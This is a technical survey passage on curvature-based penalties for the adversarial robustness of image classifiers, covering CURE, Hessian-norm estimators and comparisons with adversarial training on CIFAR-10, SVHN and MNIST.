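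Measurements on adversarially trained networks cannot show which property makes them robust, because adversarial training changes all the candidates at once. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore trained networks with a curvature penalty, CURE, and no adversarial examples. This should do little for robustness if low curvature is only a by-product of adversarial training, but if the networks become robust, adversarial examples are not essential to training. Even then, some doubt would remain about whether lower curvature is the cause, because the penalty can also reduce the gradient norm. In experiments by Srinivas and colleagues, CURE and the gradient penalty both reduced the gradient norm to 8.9, and their accuracy under attack differed by no more than a quarter of a point.

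## Turning the Hessian norm into a training penalty

A curvature penalty adds β times a norm of H to the ordinary loss, where β sets how strongly training discourages curvature. H has about 9.4 million entries per CIFAR-10 image, so the Hessians for a batch of 128 images would fill nearly 5 gigabytes. Computing them column by column would take about as much computation as 3,072 extra gradients per image. The optimiser would then have to differentiate the norm with respect to the weights, and repeat all of this at every update. Practical penalties therefore estimate the norm without building H. They multiply H by one or a few chosen directions and use the lengths of the resulting vectors.

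### Multiplying by H without building it

The simplest way to approximate a Hessian-vector product Hz is to take the difference of two gradients, as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues did to measure eigenvalues. Pearlmutter (1993) explains in *Fast Exact Multiplication by the Hessian* that the step h is awkward to choose. The approximation error grows in proportion to h, but a very small h causes rounding errors because the computer subtracts two nearly identical gradients. Standard 32-bit numbers hold about seven significant digits, so if a gradient entry near 1 changes by 0.000001, only about one digit of the change is kept.

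Pearlmutter avoided this trade-off by taking the limit analytically:

$$Hz = \frac{\partial}{\partial r}\,\nabla \ell(x+rz)\Big|_{r=0}$$

The right-hand side is an ordinary derivative with respect to a single number r. The usual rules of calculus therefore turn each line of a gradient computation into a line that computes its derivative along z. The method is exact and takes about as much computation as one more gradient. Pearlmutter derived it for the weight Hessian, but it works equally well for the input Hessian.

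Another method, which Pearlmutter credits to Werbos, gives the same vector and is easy to program with automatic differentiation. It differentiates the number gᵀz with respect to x. For example, if ℓ = x₁²x₂ and z = (1, 0), then gᵀz is 2x₁x₂. Its gradient is (2x₂, 2x₁), which at the point (1, 3) equals (6, 2), the first column of H. The difference of two gradients, divided by h = 0.1, gives (6, 2.1).

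A training penalty needs one more differentiation, because the optimiser uses the gradient of the length of Hz with respect to the weights. Double backpropagation means differentiating, with respect to the weights, a quantity that already contains an input gradient. It makes training with these penalties noticeably slower than ordinary training. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026), which studies the stability of explanations of a model's predictions, reports a slowdown of about four times for methods that explicitly penalise curvature-related terms.

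### Estimating the Frobenius norm from random directions

Suppose that the entries of z are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Then the expected squared length of Hz is exactly the squared Frobenius norm:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|Hz\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\big[z^{\top}H^2z\big] = \mathrm{trace}\big(H\,\mathbb{E}[zz^{\top}]\,H\big) = \mathrm{trace}(H^2) = \|H\|_F^2$$

The first step uses the symmetry of H. The third uses E[zzᵀ] = I, which holds because the entries of z are independent and have variance 1. The trace of H² is the sum of the squared eigenvalues. Martens, Sutskever and Swersky (2012), in *Estimating the Hessian by Back-propagating Curvature*, give this derivation and point out that z need not be Gaussian. Any distribution with E[zzᵀ] = I works, such as one that sets each entry to +1 or −1 at random.

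Penalising an input Hessian in this way is older than CURE. In *Higher Order Contractive Auto-Encoder*, Rifai and colleagues (2011) used random perturbations to penalise the Hessian of an encoder, a network that turns an input into a more useful representation. Their penalty on the encoder's first derivatives already made the representation robust to tiny corruptions of the input, and the Hessian term extended this robustness further from each training point.

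A diagonal matrix with entries 9 and 1 shows how the identity works. Its squared Frobenius norm is 81 + 1 = 82. For z = (z₁, z₂), the squared length of Hz is 81z₁² + z₂², which averages 82 because z₁² and z₂² both average 1. A single direction can give something quite different:

| Direction z | Squared length of Hz |
|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 81 |
| (0, 1) | 1 |
| Unit diagonal, (0.71, 0.71) | 41 |
| Average over all unit directions | 41 |
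| Average over Gaussian z | 82 |

In two dimensions, random unit directions give on average only half the squared norm of H, because their squared length is 1, while that of a Gaussian z averages 2. In 3,072 dimensions, they give on average only 1/3,072 of the squared norm. For example, if H's only non-zero eigenvalue is 4, its squared norm is 16, but a random unit direction gives about 0.005 on average.

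Multiplying by 3,072 corrects the average, and Gaussian directions have this correction built in, but the noise remains. With a single non-zero eigenvalue, the standard deviation of a one-direction estimate is 1.4 times the true value, and half of all draws give less than 46% of it. Averaging over 100 directions would reduce the standard deviation to 14% of the true value. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used 100 directions per image to track the Frobenius norm of their networks, but that many products at every training step would take far more computation than the attack the penalty is supposed to replace.

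Random directions work better on smaller matrices. In *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019) penalised the first derivatives of a network's outputs with respect to its input. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, a single random projection gave almost the same accuracy and the same derivative norm as the exact penalty. They drew the direction in the space of outputs, which has only ten dimensions on MNIST, one for each digit.

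### The CURE algorithm

CURE replaces the random direction with one in which curvature is likely to be high. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues chose the sign of the input gradient, partly because earlier work had found high curvature along gradient directions and partly because the gradient aligned with the top eigenvector in their own networks. The cosine between the two averaged 0.43 before adversarial fine-tuning. At that value, a unit step along the gradient captures at least 0.18ν² of the squared norm. If ν is the only large eigenvalue, a random unit direction captures 0.0003ν² on average, almost 600 times less.

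For each training image, CURE works as follows:

1. Compute the input gradient g at x.
2. Take the sign of every entry of g and divide by the length of the resulting vector. This gives the unit direction z, whose entries are all about ±0.018 on CIFAR-10.
3. Move from x to x + hz.
4. Compute the input gradient at the new point.
5. Take the squared length of the difference between the two gradients as the penalty.
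6. Update the weights to reduce the sum of the ordinary loss and the weighted penalty.

The quantity to minimise is therefore

$$\ell(x) + \beta\,\big\|\nabla\ell(x+hz)-\nabla\ell(x)\big\|^2$$

The factor 1/h² from the finite-difference formula is missing because β absorbs it. Using g itself instead of its sign gave almost identical results. The team preferred the sign because they tested against ℓ∞ attacks, and FGSM also moves in the direction of the sign.

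CURE resembles FGSM training, but FGSM training minimises the loss at the perturbed image, whereas CURE uses that image only to penalise the difference between the gradient there and the gradient at x. CURE gives some resistance to PGD, unlike FGSM training with large budgets. A ResNet-18 trained with CURE reached 36.3% accuracy under twenty-step PGD at a budget of 8/255.

For CIFAR-10, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues fine-tuned normally trained networks for 20 epochs (passes through the training data). They raised h linearly from 0 to 1.5 over the first five epochs and kept it fixed after that. The penalty weight β was 4 for a ResNet-18 and 8 for a WideResNet-28×10, which has 28 much wider layers. They used the Adam optimiser and lowered the learning rate from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁶. For SVHN, they used h = 1.25 and set β to 4 for the first ten epochs, 8 for the next five and 12 for the last five.

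These settings depend on the scale of the pixel values, which the paper gives as 0 to 255. On that scale, a step of length 1.5 changes each pixel value by 0.027, about 1/300 of the change allowed to an attacker with a budget of 8. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, the same step would change each by 6.9/255, close to the attacker's full budget. The 0-to-1 scale fits the purpose of a finite step much better, so the team may have computed gradients on that scale. Anyone reimplementing CURE should tune h and β instead of copying them.

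Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found, on 1,000 images during fine-tuning, that the Hessian's estimated Frobenius norm fell along with the penalised quantity, although penalising curvature in one direction could in principle leave the others as curved as before. One reason may be that the gradient's direction differs between images and changes as the weights change, so training penalises different directions over time.

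A network can lower the penalty by shrinking its gradients, without lowering its curvature relative to the slope. This is because the penalty depends on the difference between two gradients, which cannot be longer than their combined lengths. This may explain why Srinivas and colleagues measured much smaller gradients in CURE networks than in ordinary ones.

### Why a finite step matters for ReLU networks

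Martens and colleagues call finite differences unreliable and recommend exact products, which is the right choice for measuring the Hessian at a point. CURE instead aims to make the network robust to attack. The exact Hessian of a ReLU network misses the changes of slope at the borders between linear regions, which an attacker can exploit, so an exact penalty responds only to the curvature from the softmax and the logarithm. That curvature almost vanishes when the network is confident.

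A made-up two-class example shows the size of the effect. Suppose an attacker moves away from x along a line. At x, the correct class's logit exceeds the other by 5. This lead shrinks by 0.1 per unit of distance until the attacker crosses a border between regions at a distance of 0.5, and by 20 per unit after that. The prediction changes at a distance of about 0.75.

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
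| Exact second derivative at x | 0.00007 |
| Squared gradient difference, h = 0.25 | Less than 0.000001 |
| Squared gradient difference, h = 1 | 395 |

Only the longest step gives the optimiser a training signal. The step must be long enough to cross the borders that matter, so h should be comparable to the distance an attacker moves. A finite difference also compares the gradient only at the two ends of the step, so it misses a gradient that changes partway along and then returns to its original value.

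### Penalising the operator norm

Mustafa, Vandermeulen and Kloft (2020), in *Input Hessian Regularization of Neural Networks*, started from a guarantee that holds without a quadratic model. Let F be the logit of the predicted class minus that of another class, so that the prediction changes when F reaches zero. Let K_R be the largest operator norm that the Hessian of F takes anywhere within distance R of x. If a perturbation δ changes the prediction in a two-class problem, then

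$$\|\delta\| \;\ge\; \max_{R>0}\;\min\left\{R,\;\frac{F(x)}{\|\nabla F(x)\|+\tfrac{R}{2}K_R}\right\}$$

This is the version for Euclidean distance. Mustafa and colleagues proved it for other ℓp norms too, with matching norms for the gradient and the Hessian.

The proof bounds how much δ can lower F, which must fall by at least F(x) for the prediction to change. If ‖δ‖ ≤ R, the slope at x contributes at most ‖∇F(x)‖‖δ‖ to this fall, and the curvature between x and x + δ contributes at most ½K_R‖δ‖². Replacing one factor of ‖δ‖ in the curvature term with R and rearranging gives the fraction. The guarantee is the minimum of this fraction and R because the argument does not cover perturbations longer than R.

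Suppose that F(x) is 1, the slope is 1 and K_R is 4 at every distance. With R = 0.2, the fraction is 0.71 but the guarantee is only 0.2. With R = 1, the guarantee is 0.33. The guarantee is largest at R = 0.5, where the fraction is also 0.5. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' lower bound gives the same value for the same slope, margin and curvature, because both bounds are then solutions of the same quadratic equation. If the curvature increases away from x, K_R increases with R and the guarantee shrinks, whereas the quadratic model does not account for the increase.

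Using F instead of the loss also avoids the distortion that confidence causes. In the earlier example of a confident linear classifier, where the quadratic model of the loss failed badly, F was 9.21 with a slope of 100 and no curvature. The bound of Mustafa and colleagues is therefore 0.092, which is exactly right. However, the Hessian of F is zero inside every linear region of a ReLU network, which leaves nothing to penalise. Mustafa and colleagues therefore replaced ReLU with Swish, a smooth activation function that multiplies its input by the sigmoid of that input. They also replaced max-pooling, which has kinks too, with strided convolution.

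#### From the guarantee to a training objective

Computing K_R would require a search over every point within distance R. Mustafa and colleagues replaced it with the operator norm at x itself, on the assumption that F is close to quadratic nearby. This makes training feasible, but a small penalty no longer guarantees anything about the distance to an adversarial example. With F_j for the correct class's logit minus that of class j, the objective for each training image is

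$$\ell(x) + \beta_1\sum_{j\neq y}\Big(\|\nabla F_j(x)\| + \beta_2\,\|H_{F_j}(x)\|_{\mathrm{op}}\Big)$$

Mustafa and colleagues call the added terms the Cross-Hölder regulariser. Setting β₂ to zero leaves an older gradient penalty, the Cross-Lipschitz regulariser of Hein and Andriushchenko. A larger F_j(x) would also improve the guarantee, but minimising cross-entropy already tends to increase it.

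To find the operator norm, the algorithm searches for the unit vector v that the Hessian stretches most. For each image and each competing class, it does the following:

1. Draw a random vector v.
2. Compute the gradient of ‖Hv‖ with respect to v, using exact Hessian-vector products.
3. Add 0.1 times this gradient to v, and rescale v to unit length.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been ten updates.
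5. Hold v fixed and use ‖Hv‖ as the curvature term in the weight update.

Danskin's theorem, which also supports adversarial training, justifies holding v fixed. If v is the unique worst direction, the maximum has the same gradient with respect to the weights as ‖Hv‖ with v held fixed, so the optimiser need not differentiate through the search. As in adversarial training, the theorem applies only approximately, because ten steps may not find the true maximum.

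The search reintroduces an inner maximisation much like the one curvature penalties were meant to remove, except that it maximises curvature instead of the loss. With ten classes, each image requires nine searches of ten steps each.

The fixed step size of 0.1 is another weakness. If one eigenvalue dominates, each update adds about 0.1 times that eigenvalue to the component of v along the top eigenvector. The search succeeds almost at once when the eigenvalue is 10, but with an eigenvalue of 0.1 and the 784 inputs of an MNIST image, it typically recovers only about an eighth of the norm after ten steps. The search therefore becomes less accurate as training lowers the curvature.

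#### Results on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST

Mustafa and colleagues compared their regulariser with the Cross-Lipschitz penalty and PGD adversarial training on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. The network had four convolutional layers and two fully connected layers before the logits. They attacked each model with two versions of PGD, one that raises the cross-entropy and one that works on the logits directly. Both used 50 steps and 10 random restarts, and they reported the lower of the two accuracies.

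On MNIST, all three defences did well up to a budget of 4. Beyond that, the Cross-Hölder model had the highest accuracy. On Fashion-MNIST it again beat the Cross-Lipschitz model, but adversarial training was better up to a budget of 4. The authors describe the evaluation as preliminary.

There are several reasons to be cautious about the advantage over adversarial training. The team chose settings for all three methods by their accuracy at budgets of 3 and 4, and trained the adversarial models at a budget of 5 on MNIST and 4 on Fashion-MNIST. Much of the Cross-Hölder model's lead therefore comes at budgets for which the team had not tuned the competitors. Both attacks used gradients, so gradient masking remains possible. The paper plots budgets from 0 to 8 without naming the norm or the pixel scale, so its results cannot be compared with those at 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

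The comparison with the Cross-Lipschitz penalty is fairer, but it does not isolate the Hessian term because the gradient weight β₁ also differed between the models. On MNIST, β₁ was 0.2 for the Cross-Lipschitz model and 0.02 for the Cross-Hölder model. On Fashion-MNIST, the weights were closer, at 0.15 and 0.2 respectively.

### What each estimator misses

CURE's choice of direction can miss most of the Hessian's norm. For the earlier diagonal matrix with entries 9 and 1, a gradient along (0, 1) gives a squared length of 1, while the squared norm is 82. Mustafa and colleagues tested the approximation on an undefended MNIST network by comparing ‖Hv‖ along the gradient with its value along the direction their search had found. The gap was most often around 5, compared with norms of up to about 30, and for some images it was much larger. They concluded that the gradient direction gives a poor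 estimate of the operator norm.

The test does not settle the matter for CURE, because it used the Hessian of a difference between logits, whereas CURE penalises the curvature of the loss. That difference lacks the softmax curvature, which is the part that tends to align with the gradient. Adversarial fine-tuning also improved the alignment, and testing an undefended network cannot show whether CURE training does the same.

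A direction found by search doesn't depend on the gradient, but the operator norm ignores every eigenvalue except the largest in absolute value. This matters less for a ReLU classifier with ten classes, because its Hessian has at most nine non-zero eigenvalues, so the Frobenius norm is at most three times the operator norm. Also, once training has reduced the largest eigenvalue below the next one in absolute value, the penalty applies to that one instead.

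Cui, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizing and Improving Jacobian and Hessian Regularization*, compared random and searched directions in the same training set-up. They trained ResNet-18s from scratch for 100 epochs, with Softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, as the activation function. Besides random projection, they tried two ways of searching for the top eigenvector:

- **Power iteration** multiplies a vector by H repeatedly and rescales it each time. Starting from the unit diagonal in the two-dimensional example, a single multiplication raises the squared length of Hz from 41 to 80. Cui and colleagues show that the search used by Mustafa and colleagues is closely related to this method.
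- **The Lanczos algorithm** uses the same number of products but keeps all the earlier vectors and finds the best combination of them, so it usually converges faster.

The following table gives clean accuracy and accuracy under twenty-step ℓ∞ PGD, averaged over three runs.

| Estimator | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 93.3% | 0.0% | 73.7% | 0.0% |
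| Random projection | 38.5% | 30.0% | 13.4% | 8.2% |
| Random projection, a tenth of the weight | 84.8% | 19.5% | 61.9% | 10.1% |
| Power iteration | 70.2% | 34.8% | 43.1% | 17.3% |
| Lanczos | 73.4% | 38.5% | 46.2% | 19.6% |

Lanczos beat power iteration on both kinds of accuracy and both datasets. At full weight, random projection was worse than either on every measure. It was also unstable, with a standard deviation of 5.8 points in clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 0.1 for Lanczos. Cui and colleagues blame the variance of the estimates. The strength of the penalty probably contributed too, since a Gaussian z in 3,072 dimensions is about 55 times as long as a unit vector and produces a much larger penalty. They tested random projection at only two weights, so an intermediate weight may give a better balance.

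Lanczos gave better estimates than random projection but took longer. An epoch lasted between 89 and 291 seconds with Lanczos, depending on the number of iterations, and 60 seconds with random projection. In the same set-up, a Lanczos penalty on the first derivatives of the logits did better than any of the Hessian penalties, with 45.7% accuracy under attack and 75.6% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. The comparison did not include CURE's gradient-sign direction, which is faster to compute, so it does not show whether searching for a direction is worth the extra time.

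The Lanczos algorithm is also useful for analysing trained networks. *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (Granziol, 2026) used it with Hessian-vector products to study data poisoning, in which an attacker plants mislabelled training images that carry a small trigger pattern. Once the poisoned fraction was large enough, the top eigenvector of the input Hessian of CIFAR-10 networks showed the trigger. Some weaker poisons worked without leaving a visible trace in the curvature.

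With exact Hessian-vector products, random projection and a search for the top eigenvector measure curvature only at x. CURE samples just one other point per image. SOAR, a later penalty based on the full second-order expansion, aims to capture how the slope and the curvature combine to raise the loss, which none of these estimators does.

### The curvature-rate regulariser

Poschl (2025), in *The Curvature Rate λ*, uses input derivatives beyond the second. The curvature rate measures how quickly the norms of successive input derivatives grow. Poschl estimates it by plotting the logarithm of each norm against the order of the derivative, usually up to the fourth, and taking the slope of the best-fitting line. The accompanying regulariser penalises the derivative norms themselves, up to the fourth order.

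The rate does not measure how large the curvature is. If the first four derivatives all have a norm of 100, the rate is 0. If their norms are 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10, the rate is 2.3, although the norm of the second derivative is a thousand times smaller than in the first case. A low rate therefore does not imply a small Hessian or a robust classifier.

Poschl tested the regulariser only on MNIST and on Two Moons, an artificial dataset of points in two interlocking crescents. On MNIST it reached 99.27% accuracy, against 99.31% for sharpness-aware minimisation, and its confidence matched its accuracy slightly better. Training took 646 seconds instead of 235. Lower rates were not always better, since MNIST networks trained on many wrong labels had the lowest rates and the highest test errors. Poschl ran no adversarial attacks and left robustness to future work.

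## Clean and adversarial accuracy with the curvature penalty

CURE networks withstand attacks that reduce the accuracy of ordinary networks to almost zero, although CURE never minimises the loss on attacked images. Adversarially trained networks are more accurate under the same attacks, usually by 3 to 8 percentage points.

### Results on CIFAR-10 and SVHN

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 networks with twenty-step PGD at the usual budget of 8/255:

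| Network and test | Ordinary training | CURE | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, clean | 94.9% | 81.2% | 79.4% |
| ResNet-18, PGD | 0.0% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| WideResNet-28×10, clean | 94.6% | 83.1% | 87.3% |
| WideResNet-28×10, PGD | 0.0% | 41.4% | 45.8% |

Twenty epochs of fine-tuning with CURE raised the WideResNet's accuracy under attack from 0.0% to 41.4%, so training on adversarial examples is not essential for robustness. Clean accuracy fell sharply, by 13.7 points for the ResNet-18 and 11.5 for the WideResNet.

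On SVHN, the house-number dataset, a ResNet-18 trained with CURE had a clean accuracy of 91.1% and an adversarial accuracy of 28.4% against ten-step PGD at a larger budget of 12/255. Ordinary training gave 96.3% and 0.9%, and adversarial training gave 93% and 33%.

The adversarially trained ResNet-18 correctly classified a fifth more attacked images than the CURE one. With 10,000 test images, the sampling error of each percentage is only about half a point, so chance does not explain the gaps. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues describe CURE's robustness as "on par with adversarial training" in their abstract, but they later call their results "slightly worse", which fits the figures better. They suggest that adversarial training may have higher-order effects that a second-order penalty misses, or that their choices of h and β may not have been the best.

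The comparison is only rough. The team took the adversarial training figures from other papers, including Mądry and colleagues' paper for CIFAR-10, so the architectures and training schedules did not match exactly.

On both datasets, accuracy under PGD rose during fine-tuning with CURE as the estimated Frobenius norm of the Hessian fell. By the end, the Hessian eigenvalues of the CIFAR-10 network looked very similar to those of the adversarially fine-tuned one. We would expect this if low curvature causes robustness, but it is fairly weak evidence because CURE can also lower the gradient norm.

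### The original checks for gradient masking

A penalty on differences between gradients might make gradient attacks fail without removing the adversarial examples. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore tested the WideResNet further:

- **More attack steps.** Accuracy was 41.1% under PGD with both 40 and 100 steps, only slightly below the 41.4% with 20 steps.
- **An attack without gradients.** SPSA estimates the slope from the loss at randomly chosen nearby points, so masked gradients do not stop it. Accuracy under SPSA was 44.5%. A figure well below 41% would have been a sign of masking.
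- **A comparison image by image.** For 1,000 images, the team compared the final gap between the correct class's logit and the wrong one under SPSA and under 100-step PGD. The two attacks gave similar gaps except on a few images, where SPSA found a stronger perturbation.

The attacked SVHN images also looked somewhat like digits of the wrong class. Adversarially trained networks show the same effect, which suggests that the attacker has to change features that matter to people too.

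These checks are good evidence against severe masking. But running PGD for longer cannot show whether an attack with a different loss function, or one aimed at particular wrong classes, would find adversarial examples that PGD misses.

### Re-evaluation with AutoAttack

Croce and Hein obtained both CIFAR-10 networks from the CURE team and ran AutoAttack on the full test set. The table below compares these networks with one from Mądry's group and one trained with feature scattering, a 2019 variant of adversarial training.

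| Network | Clean | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | Targeted FAB | Square Attack | All four attacks | First reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CURE, WideResNet-28×10 | 83.11% | 41.72% | 38.50% | 38.97% | 47.69% | 38.50% | 41.4% |
| CURE, ResNet-18 | 80.41% | 36.65% | 33.70% | 34.08% | 43.46% | 33.70% | 36.3% |
| Mądry's group, WideResNet-34×10 | 87.14% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% | 47.04% |
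| Feature scattering, WideResNet-28×10 | 89.98% | 64.42% | 37.29% | 38.48% | 59.12% | 36.64% | 60.6% |

Both CURE networks have the same accuracy under all four attacks combined as under the targeted APGD attack alone. The other three attacks fooled the network from Mądry's group on another 24 of the 10,000 images, which lowered its accuracy from 44.28% to 44.04%.

CURE's accuracy fell because of the attack's loss function and targets, and probably not because the original PGD attack had a poor step size. With cross-entropy, APGD left the larger CURE network at 41.72%, no lower than PGD had. The DLR loss with five restarts lowered accuracy to 40.29%, and targeting nine wrong classes in turn lowered it to 38.50%. The ResNet-18 followed the same pattern, with 36.65%, 35.47% and 33.70%.

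A loss of 2.6 to 2.9 points means that the original evaluation overstated robustness only slightly. The network from Mądry's group lost 3.0 points in the same test, so its lead over the larger CURE network hardly changed. Defences that rely heavily on masking lost much more accuracy. Feature scattering lost 24 points, and one network fell from a reported 32.32% to 0.28%. Five networks with reported accuracies between 57% and 69% ended up below the larger CURE network.

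A stronger attack might lower CURE's adversarial accuracy further, but a collapse seems unlikely. Targeted APGD and FAB search for adversarial examples in different ways, and their results for CURE differ by less than half a point. The gradient-free Square Attack was much weaker than either, as is usual when gradients give an attacker useful information.

The ResNet-18 that Croce and Hein tested had a clean accuracy of 80.41%, compared with 81.2% in the CURE paper, so it may be a slightly different network. RobustBench lists the 38.50% result under the architecture "ResNet-18", whereas Croce and Hein give it for the WideResNet.

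### A re-implementation and a failed reproduction

Qin and colleagues compared CURE and adversarial training under more equal conditions, with the same architecture, learning-rate schedule and 110 epochs of training for both. They used softplus activations because their own method needs a smooth loss.

Their strongest attack takes each wrong class in turn and raises its logit relative to that of the correct class. For each one, it runs 200 steps from each of 20 random starting points, so with nine wrong classes it can take 36,000 gradient steps per image. The table also gives results for networks published by the original teams.

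| Network | Clean | Twenty-step attack | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CURE, published network | 80.76% | 39.76% | 37.57% |
| Adversarial training, published network | 87.25% | 48.89% | 44.54% |
| CURE, new WideResNet-28×8 | 84.31% | 48.56% | 45.43% |
| Adversarial training, new WideResNet-28×8 | 85.11% | 56.76% | 48.79% |
| CURE, new WideResNet-40×8 | 84.45% | 49.41% | 45.51% |
| Adversarial training, new WideResNet-40×8 | 85.27% | 57.94% | 49.79% |

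Under the strongest attack, the new 28-layer CURE network was 7.9 points more accurate than the published one, while adversarial training gained only 4.3 points. Qin and colleagues credit these improvements largely to the learning-rate schedule. The activation function probably also helped, since replacing ReLU with softplus raised the adversarially trained 40-layer network from 46.89% to 49.79%. The penalty can therefore do better than the original CURE results, which supports the CURE team's guess that their settings were not the best. However, a gap of 3.4 points remained between the 28-layer CURE and adversarially trained networks.

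The size of the gap also depends on the attack. Under the twenty-step attack, adversarial training led by 8.2 points on the 28-layer networks, more than twice its lead under the strongest attack. Qin and colleagues suggest that adversarial training may leave some gradient masking, which makes its networks look better under weak attacks. The original networks showed the opposite pattern under AutoAttack. Going from untargeted cross-entropy to the targeted DLR attack lowered the larger CURE network's accuracy by 3.2 points and that of the network from Mądry's group by only 0.5. It is therefore unsafe to assume that either method generally looks better under weak attacks.

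Ma, Faghri and colleagues (2020), in *SOAR*, tried an open-source implementation of CURE and then wrote their own, but neither reproduced the published results. They give no reason and do not report the accuracies they obtained. The dependence of h and β on the pixel scale may have contributed, but this is a guess. Ma and colleagues also failed to reproduce the results of Qin and colleagues' linearity penalty.

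The failure suggests that CURE is hard to set up from the published description. It gives little reason to doubt the published accuracies, because Croce and Hein tested the original networks directly. Qin and colleagues also obtained good results with their own implementation, and Srinivas and colleagues trained CURE networks that resisted small perturbations on CIFAR-100.

Ma and colleagues compared their SOAR penalty with CURE's published figures. SOAR reached 56.06% accuracy under twenty-step PGD on a ResNet-10, against 36.3% for CURE on a ResNet-18. But the targeted DLR attack lowered SOAR's accuracy to 18.25%, below the 33.70% of the CURE ResNet-18 under the same attack. Comparing two curvature penalties by PGD accuracy alone can therefore rank them in the wrong order.

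### The trade-off between clean and adversarial accuracy

Robust networks usually have lower clean accuracy, so a less robust method could still be worthwhile if it lost less of it. The next table shows how many percentage points CURE was above or below adversarial training in each comparison.

| Comparison | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | +1.8 | −7.4 |
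| Original WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | −4.2 | −4.4 |
| Original ResNet-18, SVHN | −1.9 | −4.6 |
| Original WideResNet, AutoAttack | −4.0 | −5.5 |
| Qin and colleagues, 28 layers | −0.8 | −3.4 |
| Qin and colleagues, 40 layers | −0.8 | −4.3 |

CURE had higher clean accuracy than adversarial training only with the original ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and even there its trade-off between clean and adversarial accuracy was no better. A system that picks a network at random for each image, choosing the adversarially trained one with probability 0.884 and the ordinary one otherwise, has the same clean accuracy as CURE, 81.2%. Even if the ordinary network gets every attacked image wrong, the system's adversarial accuracy is 0.884 × 43.7%, or 38.6%, which is 2.3 points higher than CURE's.

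In the other comparisons, CURE was behind on both clean and adversarial accuracy. Changing the penalty weight β would normally raise one and lower the other, so it is unlikely to close both gaps. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues report only one weight for each CIFAR-10 network, however, so their results do not rule this out. Plotting clean against adversarial accuracy for CURE at several weights and for adversarial training at several training budgets would be a better test.

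More accurate estimates of the Hessian norm have not clearly improved the trade-off either. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the Lanczos penalty of Cui and colleagues beat CURE by 2.2 points under twenty-step PGD, but its clean accuracy was 7.8 points lower. The two teams used different activation functions and training schedules, so the penalties may explain only part of the difference.

Newer robust networks lose less clean accuracy than the original CURE networks did. *VanillaBench* compares robust CIFAR-10 networks with ordinary counterparts and finds clean-accuracy gaps of 4.8 to 7.8 points where the architectures match directly. No robust network in that comparison had higher clean accuracy than its ordinary counterpart.

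### Adversarial training in 2025 and 2026

In April 2026, RobustBench ranked CURE 87th of 99 CIFAR-10 entries at the 8/255 budget. The top-ranked network had 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% AutoAttack accuracy, the latter about 35 points above CURE's. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained this network with a ten-step PGD attack and the TRADES loss. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that adds a penalty to the clean-image loss for differences between the predictions for the clean and attacked versions.

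This network differs from CURE mainly in scale. Its training data included 300 million synthetic images from generative models, and training took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. CURE's fine-tuning made 20 passes through CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, or one million image presentations.

In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) report a still better result that is not on the leaderboard. Their largest network, a vision transformer (which processes an image as a sequence of small patches), reached 95.76% clean accuracy and 74.97% under AutoAttack. They trained it for 10,000 epochs with ten-step TRADES and synthetic images on a TPU v4-256, a large system of Google's AI chips. At their reported speed of 3.18 updates per second, with 1,024 images per update, training would take about 43 hours if an epoch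 means 50,000 images.

Synthetic images account for much of the progress. Wu and colleagues trained a smaller vision transformer on different mixtures of real and synthetic images and tested it with forty-step PGD:

| Share of synthetic images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.16% | 56.85% |
| 50% | 93.28% | 71.29% |
| 90% | 94.40% | 73.77% |
| 100% | 94.41% | 73.56% |

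With enough data, clean and adversarial accuracy rose together. When Wu and colleagues lowered the weight on the TRADES penalty from 5 to 2, clean accuracy also rose from 93.39% to 95.21% without a loss of robustness (AutoAttack accuracy went from 70.98% to 71.22%). Vision transformers need unusually large amounts of data, so convolutional networks may benefit less from extra data.

Bartoldson and colleagues predict that adversarial accuracy will level off near 90%, even with more data and computation. They base this on scaling laws fitted to networks of different sizes, trained on different amounts and qualities of synthetic data. In a small study, they found that people also reached only about 90% on attacked images, because some perturbations change an image so much that the original label no longer fits. They estimate that matching this human accuracy would take about 10³⁰ operations,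 even with unlimited data.

Adversarial training also does better than CURE in small networks. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports 50.45% AutoAttack accuracy for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, averaged over four runs. The network was adversarially trained with a single attack step and a safeguard against the sudden collapse of robustness that can occur in such training. The CURE ResNet-18 scored 33.70%. A PreActResNet-18, which is about the same size, reached 58.50% on RobustBench after adversarial training with 100 million synthetic images.

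There seems to be no published test of a curvature penalty with hundreds of millions of synthetic images or with a network as large as those of the leading RobustBench entries. CURE is the only RobustBench entry with "curvature" in its title. The method allows such a test, since CURE needs only labelled images and input gradients, and synthetic images would work as well as real ones.

There is little evidence on how network size affects CURE's robustness, and it is mixed. Moving from a ResNet-18 to a WideResNet-28×10 raised CURE's accuracy under AutoAttack by 4.8 points. Qin and colleagues found that going from 28 to 40 layers raised accuracy under the strongest attack by 1.0 point for adversarial training but by less than 0.1 points for CURE.

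## Penalising departure from linearity over the whole perturbation region

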